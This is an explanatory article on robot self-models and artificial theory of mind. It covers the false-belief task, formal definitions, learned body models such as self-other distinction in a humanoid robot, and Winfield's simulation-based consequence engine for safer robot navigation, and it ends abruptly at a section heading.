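# Robot self-models and artificial theory of mind

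## What counts as modelling another mind

Theory of mind is the capacity to predict or explain what an agent does by attributing inner states to it, such as goals and beliefs. Psychologists introduced the term in work on apes and children, and since the early 2000s roboticists have tried to build the capacity into machines. One line of that work starts from a self-model, a robot's internal representation of its own body or behaviour, which the robot uses to predict the results of its actions. A robot that can predict its own movements can often predict the movements of others by similar means. Researchers disagree about what the term "theory of mind" requires, and therefore about whether such a robot has one.

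Suppose two wheeled robots approach each other along a corridor, each heading for the end the other came from. Each has an internal model, here a small simulation of itself, the walls and the other robot, in which it tests possible moves before making one. In the simulation, the other robot keeps its current heading and speed. Usually one robot turns aside first and they pass. Sometimes both turn into each other's path at the same moment, and they shuffle, as people do on a pavement, before they get by. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), the roboticist Alan Winfield reports one such shuffle in five runs.

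Each robot here is both an observer, which predicts the other's behaviour, and an actor, whose behaviour the other predicts. A person walking down the same corridor might think that the woman ahead wants to get past, has noticed him and expects him to keep left. Neither robot's simulation contains anything that corresponds to wanting, noticing or expecting.

### From chimpanzees to the false-belief task

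Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked the original question in the title of their article, *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* They say an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They call this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the individual can use the states it infers to predict behaviour.

Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched four short videotapes of a person in a cage trying to reach bananas, which hung overhead, lay outside the bars, or lay beyond a box that was empty or loaded with cement blocks. The trainer froze the end of each tape, gave Sarah two photographs, one showing a solution, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the cement-block problem.

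Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah understood that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, but they also considered other explanations. They ruled out the possibility that she was matching objects in the photographs to objects on the screen, because every object appeared in every scene. She might have been completing a familiar sequence, since she had often reached for things in her own cage. Or she might have picked what she would do in the actor's place, which they called empathy. To distinguish empathy from a fuller theory of mind, they proposed changing the actor. If Sarah's choices changed too, she would be drawing on something about that person and not only on herself. In *Social Cognition and Metacognition in Great Apes* (2022), Tomasello still considers association a possible explanation, since a single language-trained ape may just have linked doors with keys.

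In Sarah's test the actor's view of the situation and the facts of the situation pointed to the same photograph. A sharper test needs them to point in different directions. The false-belief task does this, and according to *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* the idea for it came from responses to the 1978 article. Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, gave it to children between three and nine years old. The best-known story goes as follows:

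1. A boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play.
2. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The child taking the test sees this and Maxi does not.
3. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks where he will look for the chocolate.

An observer who considers only where the chocolate is will answer "the drawer". To answer "the cupboard", the child has to keep separate track of where Maxi thinks it is, and predict from that outdated belief. None of the three- to four-year-olds chose the right place in both of the stories they heard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory does not account for the failures, because the four- to six-year-olds had forgotten where the object started out in only about a fifth of their errors. In the next part of the stories, the returning character wanted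 either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. Of the children who had predicted the search correctly, 85% also worked out that he would send the friend to the empty place and the rival, by mistake, to the right one. These children could therefore combine what he believed with what he wanted. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same shift, from consistently wrong to consistently right, in children worldwide, typically in the preschool years.

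A child could pass the task without modelling another person's mind by using a behaviour rule, which links observable circumstances to behaviour without mentioning any inner state. One such rule is "people look for things where they left them".

Whether chimpanzees count as modelling other minds came to depend on which ability was meant. *The Social Brain Is Not Enough* recounts that, ten years after the first article, Premack granted apes an understanding of what others want and perceive, but no longer of what they believe. In a passage reproduced in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, Call and Tomasello gave a definite yes if "theory of mind" is read broadly and a tentative no if it means understanding false beliefs. Later evidence has challenged even the tentative no. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, describes an experiment by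 Krupenye and colleagues in which great apes passed a false-belief test designed for infants, which relies on where the subject looks in anticipation.

### Two definitions

Winfield found no single definition of theory of mind in use and settled on one from Carruthers and Smith, which describes it as the ability to explain and predict the actions of oneself and of other intelligent agents. This definition does not specify how the predictions must be made.

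The comparative psychologists Penn and Povinelli define a system as having a theory of mind if it predicts or explains another agent's behaviour by postulating "unobservable inner states particular to the cognitive perspective of that agent" that causally influence what the agent does. Jung (2026) quotes this definition in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, which argues that robots need not read minds. The system need not work like a theory, but the states it postulates must be hidden, must affect behaviour, and must belong to the other agent's perspective, so that they can differ from the observer's own.

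One of the corridor robots meets the first definition but not the second. It predicts its own path and the other robot's, and it can explain its own turn in a limited sense, since its simulation showed a collision if it went straight. But it stores only observable facts about the other robot, so it would make the same prediction about a barrel rolling at the same speed.

Winfield acknowledges that none of the robots would pass Premack and Woodruff's tests, yet counts the corridor shuffle as arguably a case of false belief, because each robot wrongly predicted that the other would go straight on. This conflates making a mistaken prediction with attributing one to another agent. The false-belief task tests attribution, and three-year-olds fail it despite having many false beliefs of their own. Neither robot attributed a mistaken prediction to the other.

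The looser definition is still useful because an experimenter can check whether a robot meets it by watching behaviour, without first settling what a mental state is. Winfield points out that there is no agreement on that question even for humans and animals. But the looser definition also includes any system that tracks moving objects competently, provided that some of the objects are intelligent. The stricter definition is better for asking whether a robot models minds, and it assumes less about the nature of minds than it may seem to. A belief, for this purpose, is just what an agent takes to be the case, so a robot whose map marks the left-hand path as safe has a machine analogue of a belief. Another robot can represent that entry as wrong, and we don't have to assume that either robot is conscious.

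### Simulation theory and theory-theory

Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people understand one another. According to theory-theory, we apply innate or learned general knowledge of how minds produce behaviour, much as we apply a rough knowledge of physics to falling objects. According to simulation theory, we run our own decision processes as if we were in the other person's place and attribute the result to them.

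Maxi's story shows how the two accounts differ. On the first, a child reasons that people do not learn of changes they have not witnessed and that they search where they think a thing is, so Maxi will go to the cupboard. On the second, the child imagines putting the chocolate in the cupboard, going out, and later returning to the cupboard to get it. This simulation gives the right answer only if the child keeps its own knowledge of the drawer out of it. Otherwise the child will make the mistake young children make and predict that Maxi will go to the drawer. Premack and Woodruff met the same difficulty with their empathy reading. They noted that an animal would have to know what a three-year-old knows in order to choose as a three-year-old would, and that this already looks like an inference about someone else's knowledge.

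For a robot builder, the choice between simulation and explicit rules is largely practical. A robot that can already simulate its own next actions has most of the machinery it needs to simulate another robot of the same make, and improving its self-model also improves its predictions of those robots, with no extra work. Winfield said he had no preference in principle and chose simulation because engineers could build an embedded simulator. Simulation works less well when the other agent has a different body or program, as a person does. A builder may then prefer explicit rules about how such agents behave, which can also take little computation and be easy to inspect. The usual objection to rules is that too many are needed. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, considers it wasteful for a mind to generate and store a very large number of theories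 about other people.

Many systems combine simulation with rules. The corridor robots simulate themselves in detail but predict the other robot's movement with one simple rule, so Winfield classes them as a hybrid of simulation theory and theory-theory. This describes the machinery fairly, but it is little evidence that a system models minds, since both rules and simulations may represent only physical things such as velocity, wheels and walls. Builders who have chosen between the two methods still have to decide what the model will represent.

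### From position to nested belief

A robot can represent another agent at several levels, ordered roughly from simplest to most complex: the agent's position, its motion, its goal, what it sees, what it believes, and what it believes about the beliefs of others. The middle levels follow the philosopher Butterfill and the psychologist Apperly, who asked in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013) how little someone would have to represent to keep track of what others perceive and believe.

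For position, the robot stores a set of coordinates. That is enough to steer round a parked machine.

Modelling motion also requires a velocity, or a few past positions from which to compute one, and a rule for predicting later positions. In the simplest rule, the position after a short time Δt is x + vΔt, where x is the present position and v the velocity. The corridor robots model nothing beyond motion.

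A robot that models another robot's goal stores the outcome that the other's movements are directed at, such as reaching the east door, separately from any particular path. If a trolley blocks the way, a motion model predicts that the other robot will run into it or stop in front of it, whereas a goal model predicts that the robot will go round. Butterfill and Apperly deliberately keep the notion of a goal minimal. An outcome is the goal of some movements if they occur in order to bring it about. In the simplest version, the movements occur now partly because movements of that type have brought the outcome about before. Someone can understand this without any notion of a desire inside the agent.

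The robot has to work out which nearby objects the other agent sees, using that agent's position and orientation, the lighting and any barriers in between. Psychologists call this perspective-taking. A pillar may hide a box on the robot's map from the other agent, so the robot needs a separate, shorter list of objects for that agent. Butterfill and Apperly say that an agent "encounters" the objects in its field, and they add the rule that an agent cannot direct an action at an object it has never encountered. This rule could explain why, in an experiment by Hare and colleagues, subordinate chimpanzees went for hidden food more often when a dominant rival had not seen anyone hide it.

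To represent another agent's belief, an observer needs a record that persists after the agent stops seeing the object and that may contradict the observer's own map. The minimal version, which Butterfill and Apperly call registration, links an agent, an object and a location, such as Maxi, the chocolate and the cupboard. An agent registers an object at the place where it most recently encountered it, and the registration is correct if the object is still there. If the observer treats correct registration only as a condition of success, it can predict that Maxi will fail to get the chocolate, but not where he will go. If it also treats registration as a cause of action, it can predict that Maxi will act as if the chocolate were in the cupboard. The false-belief task requires this second use because the observer must predict where Maxi will look.

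Registration still falls short of belief in the ordinary sense, as Butterfill and Apperly show with an example. Suppose Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore but doesn't know that Charly is also Samantha. He need not believe that Samantha is in Baltimore, and he may look for her elsewhere. Registration, however, relates Mitch to the woman herself, so if he registers Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there. It therefore can't explain why he searches elsewhere. A robot painted red on one side and blue on the other would create the same problem. A visitor who sees each side on a different occasion may conclude that there are two robots, and an observer that tracks only the robot's true identity can't record this mistake. It would need to store how the visitor represents the robot, as well as which robot the visitor saw and where.

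At the top of the ladder, one agent has a belief about another agent's belief. In the corridor, an example would be "the other robot expects me to go straight on". Such beliefs can nest further, though Premack and Woodruff estimate that people are comfortable with only about four steps. Research on machines has mostly stayed at the first step. *Theory of Mind in Robots and Intelligent Systems* (Gurney, Hughes, Pynadath and colleagues, 2025) summarises Tavella and colleagues' criticism of this focus. Nesting would not necessarily end the shuffle either, because two identical robots that each expect the other to give way may both drive on.

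The steps are ordered by content. Butterfill and Apperly do not offer them as a history of how children or species acquire them, and a robot could compute lines of sight without representing any goals. Competing definitions place the start of theory of mind at different steps. The motion step already meets Winfield's definition. Butterfill and Apperly consider a definition close to Penn and Povinelli's, on which theory of mind begins with attributing states that stand between circumstances and behaviour and play some of the roles of mental states. Of Butterfill and Apperly's steps, only registration as a cause of action meets this definition. Goals are harder to place. In Butterfill and Apperly's thin sense, a goal is an outcome and not an inner state. But if a robot represented "heading for the east door" as a setting inside another machine, one that steers that machine and could differ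 from the robot's own, it would seem to satisfy Penn and Povinelli's wording. A still more demanding definition requires metarepresentation, which means representing representations as representations, and even registration does not meet it.

### A formal definition

Cuzzolin offers what the paper presents as the first rigorous formal definition of machine theory of mind. Let A be the set of possible agents, E the set of environments as the observer perceives them, M a space of models and O a space of outputs, which Cuzzolin calls insights. Machine theory of mind is then the problem of learning a mapping

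f : A × E → M

that assigns a model m to an agent in an environment, where each model is itself a mapping

m : E → O

from the perceived environment to insights about the agent. These may include its intention, its next decision or its emotional state. A second version lets f take a class of agents and return a model for that class, and it indexes both mappings by time, so that the observer can revise them. A robot could begin with one model for all pedestrians and later split off a separate model for a colleague it meets every day.

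The formalism separates the model of a particular agent, m, from the process that produces such models, f. Discussions of robots often blur the two. A robot with a fixed rule for how others move has an m but no real f. The definition comes with eight principles, which require, among other things, that the observer keep learning throughout its life, start from a simulation of itself when it has no evidence about the other agent, combine simulation with hypotheses, seek new evidence when the case is ambiguous, handle nested beliefs and represent its own uncertainty.

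The formulas do not settle the dispute over inner states, because Cuzzolin deliberately leaves the nature of the insights open. Most are meant to be mental states, but some are observable. If O contains only future positions, a system that learns to extrapolate the paths of pedestrians fits both mappings. Elsewhere in the paper, Cuzzolin distinguishes trajectory prediction from theory of mind because it cannot explain the reasons behind behaviour, but that requirement appears in the motivation for the definition, not in the definition itself. The principles are also open to dispute because several concern how a system acquires its abilities. A robot that was built with a complete and accurate model of human belief and never learned anything afterwards would violate the first principle, however well it did on Maxi's story.

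Cuzzolin accepts that in realistic settings nobody can give a learner the true mental states of the people it observes, so the learner has to check its model by comparing the behaviour it predicted with what they actually did. Two models can predict behaviour equally well even if only one of them represents any of the other agent's beliefs.

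## How a robot learns its own body and tells it from others

A robot that starts from a simulation of itself, as Cuzzolin's principles require, needs a self-model. Engineers usually supply this model as design drawings and equations, written before the machine is built. Such a model goes out of date when a part bends or wears, and it does not show which body in a camera image is the robot's. Over the past twenty years, roboticists have built machines that learn models of their own bodies from experience. In 2026 one group trained a humanoid robot to first pick out its own body among others and then learn its shape.

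### What a self-model contains

At its simplest, a body self-model is a function from joint angles to positions. Take a flat arm with two links of lengths a and b. If the shoulder is at angle θ₁ and the elbow bends by a further θ₂, the hand is at

x = a cos θ₁ + b cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = a sin θ₁ + b sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

The robot can use these equations to predict where a command will put its hand and to search for the angles that would put the hand on a cup. If an accident bends the second link, the equations no longer fit the arm and the hand misses. A robot that learns its self-model has to estimate the function from its movements and what its sensors record of them.

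Some learned models keep explicit links and joints, like the equations above. Others use a neural network to predict whether the body fills a given point in space at given joint angles. The predictions for all points make up an occupancy field. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes another model, which predicts how each point on the body will move in response to a motor command. This model suits soft hands because a few joint angles cannot describe their shape.

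### From stick figures to video

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints that worked out its own layout. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A search program then produced fifteen candidate models, rather like stick figures, that could explain the recording. The program looked for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, and the robot performed it to test them. After sixteen cycles the robot used the best model to plan a walk. The procedure found the right arrangement of parts in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that relied on random movements. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot inferred the change and found a new gait. Winfield (2014) points out in *Robots with Internal Models* that the model covered the robot but not its surroundings.

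Lipson's laboratory later used cameras. Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) describes an arm that moved for three hours inside a ring of five cameras and learned what space its body occupied, to within about 1% of its workspace. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used one camera instead of five.

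Their arm has four joints and moves through its whole range while a fixed camera takes small pictures. The program pairs each picture with the joint angles at that moment. The researchers used 10,000 pairs for training and validation and kept 2,000 for testing. A colour filter turns each picture into a silhouette. The network takes a point in space and the joint angles, and estimates whether the arm fills that point and whether the camera can see it. Combining these estimates along each line of sight gives a predicted silhouette, and training reduces its difference from the real one. The base of the arm turns and tilts, which has the same effect as moving a camera around a stationary arm and so resolves the depth that a single fixed camera would normally leave uncertain.

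Using this model, the arm traced a spiral and avoided obstacles whose positions it had in advance, although it had no equations for its own geometry. Hu and colleagues then fitted a bent link to imitate damage. The predicted silhouettes stopped matching the camera's, which revealed the damage, and retraining on new pictures made them match again. They measured this recovery in images, and they list the reliance on two-dimensional images as a limitation.

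The limitation matters because a self-model can look right and still send the hand to the wrong place. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) compared two models of a simulated seven-joint arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. Their images were almost equally good (0.55 decibels apart on a standard measure), but one model misplaced the hand by 34.19 mm on average and the other by 2.49 mm. These models are of a different type from Hu's, so the numbers don't carry over, but anyone who wants to use a self-model for control still has to check it against where the hand actually goes.

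### Finding the right body in the picture

Hu's arm was the only moving thing in front of a plain background, so a colour filter could find it. A colour filter won't work in a room with a second robot of the same make. Earlier researchers used movement instead. Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot* describes Nico, a humanoid robot designed by Brian Scassellati. Nico used what Scassellati called "this dumb simple algorithm" to identify its reflection, checking whether the arm in the mirror moved when its own arm did.

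In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) replaced this check with a learned prediction. Their robot waved its arm at irregular intervals in front of a mirror and learned to predict where its hand would appear for given joint angles. It then compared its predictions with what it saw. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the error, each comparison added −e²/2σ² to the evidence that the robot was looking at itself, where e is the distance between the predicted and observed hand positions and σ² is the variance the model expects. Large errors counted heavily against self-recognition. The robot recognised itself in all of its mirror trials, ten from each of ten positions. It also rejected a similar robot that waved at different moments and a person who tried to copy it. Lanillos and colleagues concede that the robot would misidentify another body as its own if that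 body moved in perfect time with it.

Learning a model of a whole body is a circular problem, because the robot needs pictures of its body to learn the model but seems to need the model to tell which pictures show its body. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a way around this problem in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*. They used a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, and a colour camera fixed 1.93 metres in front of it. Ready-made segmentation software cut two silhouettes out of each frame, one of the robot and one of a "distractor", which was either a person or a second robot. The system also received the robot's joint angles and the direction it faced, but no information about the robot's shape or which silhouette was the robot's.

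Suppose the robot has its left arm raised. One of the two silhouettes in the current frame must then show a raised left arm. In frames from other moments probably neither does, because the robot was in a different pose. Contrastive training, which teaches a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, turns this difference into a signal:

1. One network converts the joint readings of frame i into a vector fᵢ. Another converts the two silhouettes into vectors g₁ and g₂. All have length 1, so the dot product f·g measures how well a silhouette matches the readings.
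2. The program gives each silhouette a weight proportional to exp(f·g/τ) and adds the two weighted vectors to get one vector hᵢ for the frame. With τ set at 0.003, the better match gets almost all the weight.
3. The program compares fᵢ with the frame vectors of all 32 frames in a batch and adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(fᵢ·hᵢ/0.01) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·hⱼ/0.01) ]

The loss is small when the readings match their own frame much better than the other 31. Selecting the robot's silhouette lowers the loss, because the distractor's pose changes independently of the robot's joints. The networks therefore learn to select the robot without labels showing which silhouette is correct.

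Chen and colleagues trained and tested the system separately on 25,667 real frames with a person and 9,000 simulated frames with two identical robots. For comparison, they gave the same scenes and joint angles to four vision-language models, which take images and text as input, and to a version of their own system that gave both silhouettes equal weight. Random guessing would be right half the time.

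| Method | Robot and person | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' system | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| The same with equal weights | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 (Mistral 7B) | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 7B) | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |

The identical robots provide the stronger evidence, since a system could tell a robot from a person by appearance alone. The comparison with the vision-language models is less informative because they had no training on the task, whereas the winning system learned from thousands of frames taken from the same viewpoint. Their scores show that general models available in mid-2026 could not reliably match joint angles to a body on request, but not whether they could learn to.

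The system's accuracy also depends on its settings. It fell from 99.69% to 68.84% when the researchers raised τ to 0.3, and to 89.74% when they stopped rescaling the silhouettes to a common size. The 99.69% figure comes from the settings that did best on the validation frames, so accuracy on new recordings might be somewhat lower.

The method should struggle to distinguish two identical robots in the same pose, facing the same way, because it ignores each silhouette's position and size and judges each frame alone. The experiment hardly tested this, because the researchers paired their simulated robots at random. In a factory, identical machines may well perform the same movement side by side. Lanillos's robot had the same weakness, but it could use timing to distinguish the other body if that body moved after a short delay.

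### From silhouettes to a solid body

Once the system has selected the robot's silhouettes, they become the training data for an occupancy field. The network receives a point in space, a viewing direction and the robot's state, which here includes its position as well as its joint angles. It returns a density σ and a visibility v between 0 and 1. The program draws a line from the camera through each pixel and samples points along it. Point k blocks a fraction αₖ = 1 − exp(−σₖδₖ) of the light, where δₖ is the distance to the next point. The predicted value of the pixel is

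M = Σₖ Tₖ αₖ vₖ, with Tₖ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₖ₋₁)

where Tₖ is the fraction of light that gets past the earlier points. Training pushes M towards 1 inside the silhouette and towards 0 outside it. A single silhouette shows only that the body lies somewhere along certain lines. Thousands of them, in different poses and orientations, narrow down where.

To test how much this stage depends on choosing the right body, Chen and colleagues swapped some of the robot's silhouettes for the distractor's. They scored the result by overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true silhouettes divided by the total area the two cover. With every silhouette correct, the score was 0.902, and the system's own selections did equally well. The score fell to 0.867 with 10% of the silhouettes wrong, 0.522 with 40% wrong, and 0.107 with half wrong. Because there were only two candidates, selections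 that were half wrong gave no information about which body was the robot's. Lower error rates still left a faint extra body around the distractor.

The finished model was good enough for simple tasks. The robot had to touch a small lamp, which lit when its hand came within about 100 mm, and it succeeded in 44 of 50 trials. When the lamp was behind a board with a round hole, the robot succeeded in 10 of 14 trials. It also copied a person's whole-body poses with an average error of 36.1 mm, but it needed external support because the model does not include gravity or contact forces and could not keep the robot balanced.

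The fixed external camera limits all of these results. The robot learned its body by seeing it from the outside, whereas a humanoid with a camera in its head would mostly see its own hands and forearms. Every scene also contained exactly two candidates, one of which was the robot. The system picks the better match and cannot reject both, so if the robot left the picture, the system would identify somebody else as the robot. The researchers did not test the system with crowds or, outside simulation, with identical robots.

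### What a body model adds to theory of mind

Chen and colleagues argue that imitation, coordination and theory of mind all presuppose a boundary between self and other. Some boundary does seem necessary, since a robot that mistook another robot's arm for its own would plan with the wrong arm and have no separate agent to attribute a goal to. But engineers can supply the boundary, as they did by giving each corridor robot separate entries for itself and the other machine. Learning it is useful mainly when nobody can provide it in advance.

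A robot learns very little about anyone else by identifying its own body. Once the system has chosen the robot's silhouette, it does not use the other one again. The self-model contains geometry but no goals or beliefs. Even the robot's own goal of touching the lamp comes from outside the model, as a target point for the program that searches for joint angles. So even a perfect model of this kind would not help a robot predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate.

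Maxi's story requires a different distinction, between one's own knowledge and another's belief, and a child who knows which hands are its own can still fail to make it. Infants of three to five months already detect the match between the leg movements they feel and those they see, according to studies that Chen and colleagues cite, but they won't pass the false-belief task for years. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024) make a similar distinction in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*. They assign body ownership and the sense of causing one's own actions to a "minimal self", which needs no beliefs about itself, and place theory of mind in a later "extended self".

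A body model could still help a robot simulate others. When the G1 copies a person's pose, it finds the joint angles that would put its own body in roughly the same position. But under simulation theory, the robot would also have to run a decision process, and a map from joint angles to occupied space doesn't contain one. Winfield's 2014 design comes closer because its simulation includes a copy of the robot's controller and its surroundings. After an earlier self-modelling project, Columbia Engineering reported that Lipson's group was exploring whether robots could model their own minds.

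### "Self-awareness" and consciousness

Builders of self-models often call their robots self-aware. Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* uses the phrase "kinematic self-awareness" for what Hu's arm acquired. Kinematics is the geometry of motion, so the phrase is accurate if it means only that the arm can predict where its parts will be. The two-link equations make the same prediction for a simpler arm, and nobody would call them aware. Lipson has called the earlier five-camera arm's self-awareness "trivial compared to that of humans".

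Winfield requires more than an internal model for "functional self-awareness". The model supplies the "self", but the robot's behaviour must justify the word "aware", especially in new situations it has neither been programmed nor learned to handle. In his example, a robot with a wall to its left and a hole ahead simulates four possible moves and rules out the two that end in a crash or a fall. Winfield says this robot would have no sentience and would fail the mirror test, yet he calls it minimally self-aware. In Robohub's *Robot know thyself*, he gives a less demanding example of minimal self-awareness, a robot that senses its low battery and goes to recharge, which a designer could program with a single rule.

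These labels don't match the usual tests. Lanillos's robot recognises its movements in a mirror, but Lanillos and colleagues say this is not the conscious process described in humans or elephants. "Functional self-awareness" is best read as meaning that the robot uses a model of itself to choose what to do, which it can do without having any experiences.

Some researchers make stronger claims on weaker evidence. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) connected the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to the sensors of a wheeled robot and had it estimate what it was, how big it was and how it moved. Gemini first answered "static sensing unit" and later settled on a mobile indoor robot. A second language model graded the answers and gave the size estimates an average of 3.14 out of 5, although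 they were wrong by 41 to 56%. The researchers conclude that the system acquired coherent self-recognition, a prerequisite for a minimal self. But a person who read the same sensor records could make the same guesses about somebody else's robot. The test shows that the model can identify a machine from sensor data, but gives little reason to think that it represents the machine as itself.

Body models have some bearing on the debate about machine consciousness. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reproduces a list of possible indicators of consciousness that Butlin, Long and colleagues published in 2023. One of them is embodiment, which requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs and to use that model in perception or control. Hu's arm and the G1 come close to meeting it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) includes a similar indicator and adds that the system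 should be surprised when the expected relation breaks down. The jump in prediction error after Hu's arm received its bent link might count as surprise in a weak sense, though a badly calibrated camera would produce the same jump. Embodiment is only one indicator, and *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* argues that even meeting all of them would not settle whether a machine is conscious.

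## Simulating itself and the robots around it

A robot can predict where its arm will be from a model of its body, but to predict what will happen if it drives across a busy room, it also needs models of its own controller, the room, and whatever else is moving there. Winfield combined these in the consequence engine, an architecture in which a robot simulates each possible next action and scores the predicted outcome before acting. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) give the fullest account of a working version in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*. They built it for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot with a top speed of about 0.1 metres per second, which had to drive along a corridor while five other e-pucks moved around in it.

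### How the engine chooses an action

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it. About twice a second, it goes through these steps:

1. A tracker supplies the position and heading of every robot. Blum and colleagues used a motion-capture system, which follows reflective markers on top of the robots.
2. The engine takes a list of candidate actions, which the designer fixed in advance. Each action is to drive towards a particular point while steering away from anything very close. The points form a grid of six by three along the corridor.
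3. For each candidate, a simulator starts from the present scene and runs it forward. The simulated robot carries out the action while the other simulated robots follow their own programs.
4. The engine checks the simulated paths. It counts the action as dangerous if any other robot comes within 0.22 m at any moment.
5. The engine gives each action a score.
6. The controller carries out the action with the highest score. At the next update, the engine discards its results and starts again.

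The score V of an action a is

V(a) = s(a) if the simulation shows no danger

V(a) = s(a) − 100 × s_max if it does

Here s(a) is the task value, which rises towards the far end of the corridor and falls slightly with distance from the straight route, and s_max is the highest task value on the list. Suppose driving straight ahead is worth 10 and bearing left is worth 7. If another robot comes too close on the straight route in the simulation, driving straight scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, and the robot bears left. The penalty is so large that any safe action beats any dangerous one, and among the safe actions the robot takes the one with the highest task value.

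The penalty is the same however serious the danger is, so a predicted gap of 21 cm lowers a candidate's value as much as a predicted crash. If every candidate is dangerous, the robot therefore takes the one with the highest task value, however bad the predicted encounter. For cases like this, Winfield had suggested in 2014 that the engine estimate the degree of risk, so that the robot could choose the least unsafe action.

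The third step lets the engine predict swerves that it would miss if it only extended each robot's path in a straight line. The other five robots drive straight ahead at a fixed speed and swerve when their infrared sensors detect something nearby. If two of them are about to meet, the simulation shows them swerving apart, possibly into the planning robot's path.

Winfield also argued in 2014 that a robot with such an engine cannot be less safe than the same robot without one. If the engine wrongly rates a safe action as dangerous, the robot is only overcautious. If it wrongly rates a dangerous action as safe, the robot does no worse than it would without the engine. Winfield considers the two errors separately, but they can occur together. Suppose the controller alone would have driven straight on, safely. If the engine wrongly rules that out and wrongly allows a left turn into another robot's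 path, the engine has caused a near miss.

### Thirty futures in half a second

The engine has half a second for each decision. On the laptop that Blum and colleagues used, the simulator ran at about 600 times real speed, which gives

0.5 s × 600 = 300 simulated seconds

An e-puck at top speed covers a metre in 10 seconds, which Blum and colleagues judged to be about as much warning as the robot needed. The engine can therefore simulate about 300 ÷ 10 = 30 futures per decision.

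In each of these futures the robot keeps to one action, although the real robot can change its action every half second. A ten-second plan contains 20 decisions with 18 candidate actions each, which makes 18²⁰ possible plans, or more than 10²⁵. Blum and colleagues simulate only the plans that repeat a single action, and they accept that this shortcut will not transfer well to robots with more complex behaviour.

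They saved further computing time with an attention area around the robot, which extended less far behind it than in front. The engine ignored target points and other robots outside this area, so it ran only about nine simulations per decision.

The engine also adjusts how far ahead it simulates, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe result, it lengthens the next simulation of that action by 50%. After a dangerous result, it shortens the simulation by 20% and reruns it at once. For example, if the robot is due to come too close to another in 10 seconds, a 12-second simulation will show the danger but the 9.6-second rerun will not, so the action counts as safe for the moment. Shorter simulations are useful because some robot will eventually come close in a crowded corridor, so a long enough simulation would rate every action as dangerous and not help the robot choose. Distant predictions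 are also less accurate, because small errors in the starting positions and in the simulator grow with time.

### The corridor experiment

Blum and colleagues tested the engine in an arena 2.2 m long and 1 m wide. The five other robots served as proxy humans, or stand-ins for people, and started from random positions. Blum and colleagues compare them to pedestrians absorbed in their phones. Without the engine, the robot drove straight for the far end and steered away only from what its infrared sensors detected within a few centimetres. The researchers ran 54 pairs of trials with real robots and 88 in simulation. Both runs in a pair, one with the engine and one without, began from the same positions.

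| Average per run | Real, no engine | Real, engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with another robot within 0.22 m | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Run time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

Unsafe time for the real robots fell from roughly 5 seconds per run to well under 1, calculated by multiplying average run time by the average percentage of unsafe time. The lower percentage was therefore not mainly a result of longer runs. Blum and colleagues report that the safer runs took about 50% more time and covered about 30% more distance, and Scientific American's *How to Make a Robot Use Theory of Mind* repeats the first figure. For the real robots alone, the increases were 61% and 37%.

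In his later overview, Winfield says that the likelihood of a proxy human coming within the safety radius "falls to zero". It came close to zero in simulation, but the real robots still spent 2.0% of their time too close to another robot. Blum and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between a simulator and the physical world. In the simulated runs, the same simulator produced both the predictions and the events, so the predictions were unusually accurate. The researchers also excluded the 10 to 20% of simulated runs in which a robot got stuck against a wall or another robot.

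The experiment shows that the whole system keeps its distance much better than a robot that only reacts, but not how much of the improvement comes from simulating the future. The robot without the engine avoided collisions, but its sensors could not detect a robot 22 cm away, so it could not keep that distance. The robot with the engine received every position from the motion-capture system. A more informative comparison would have given both robots the same positions and let the one without the engine predict the others' movements with a simple formula.

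### Two robots with engines

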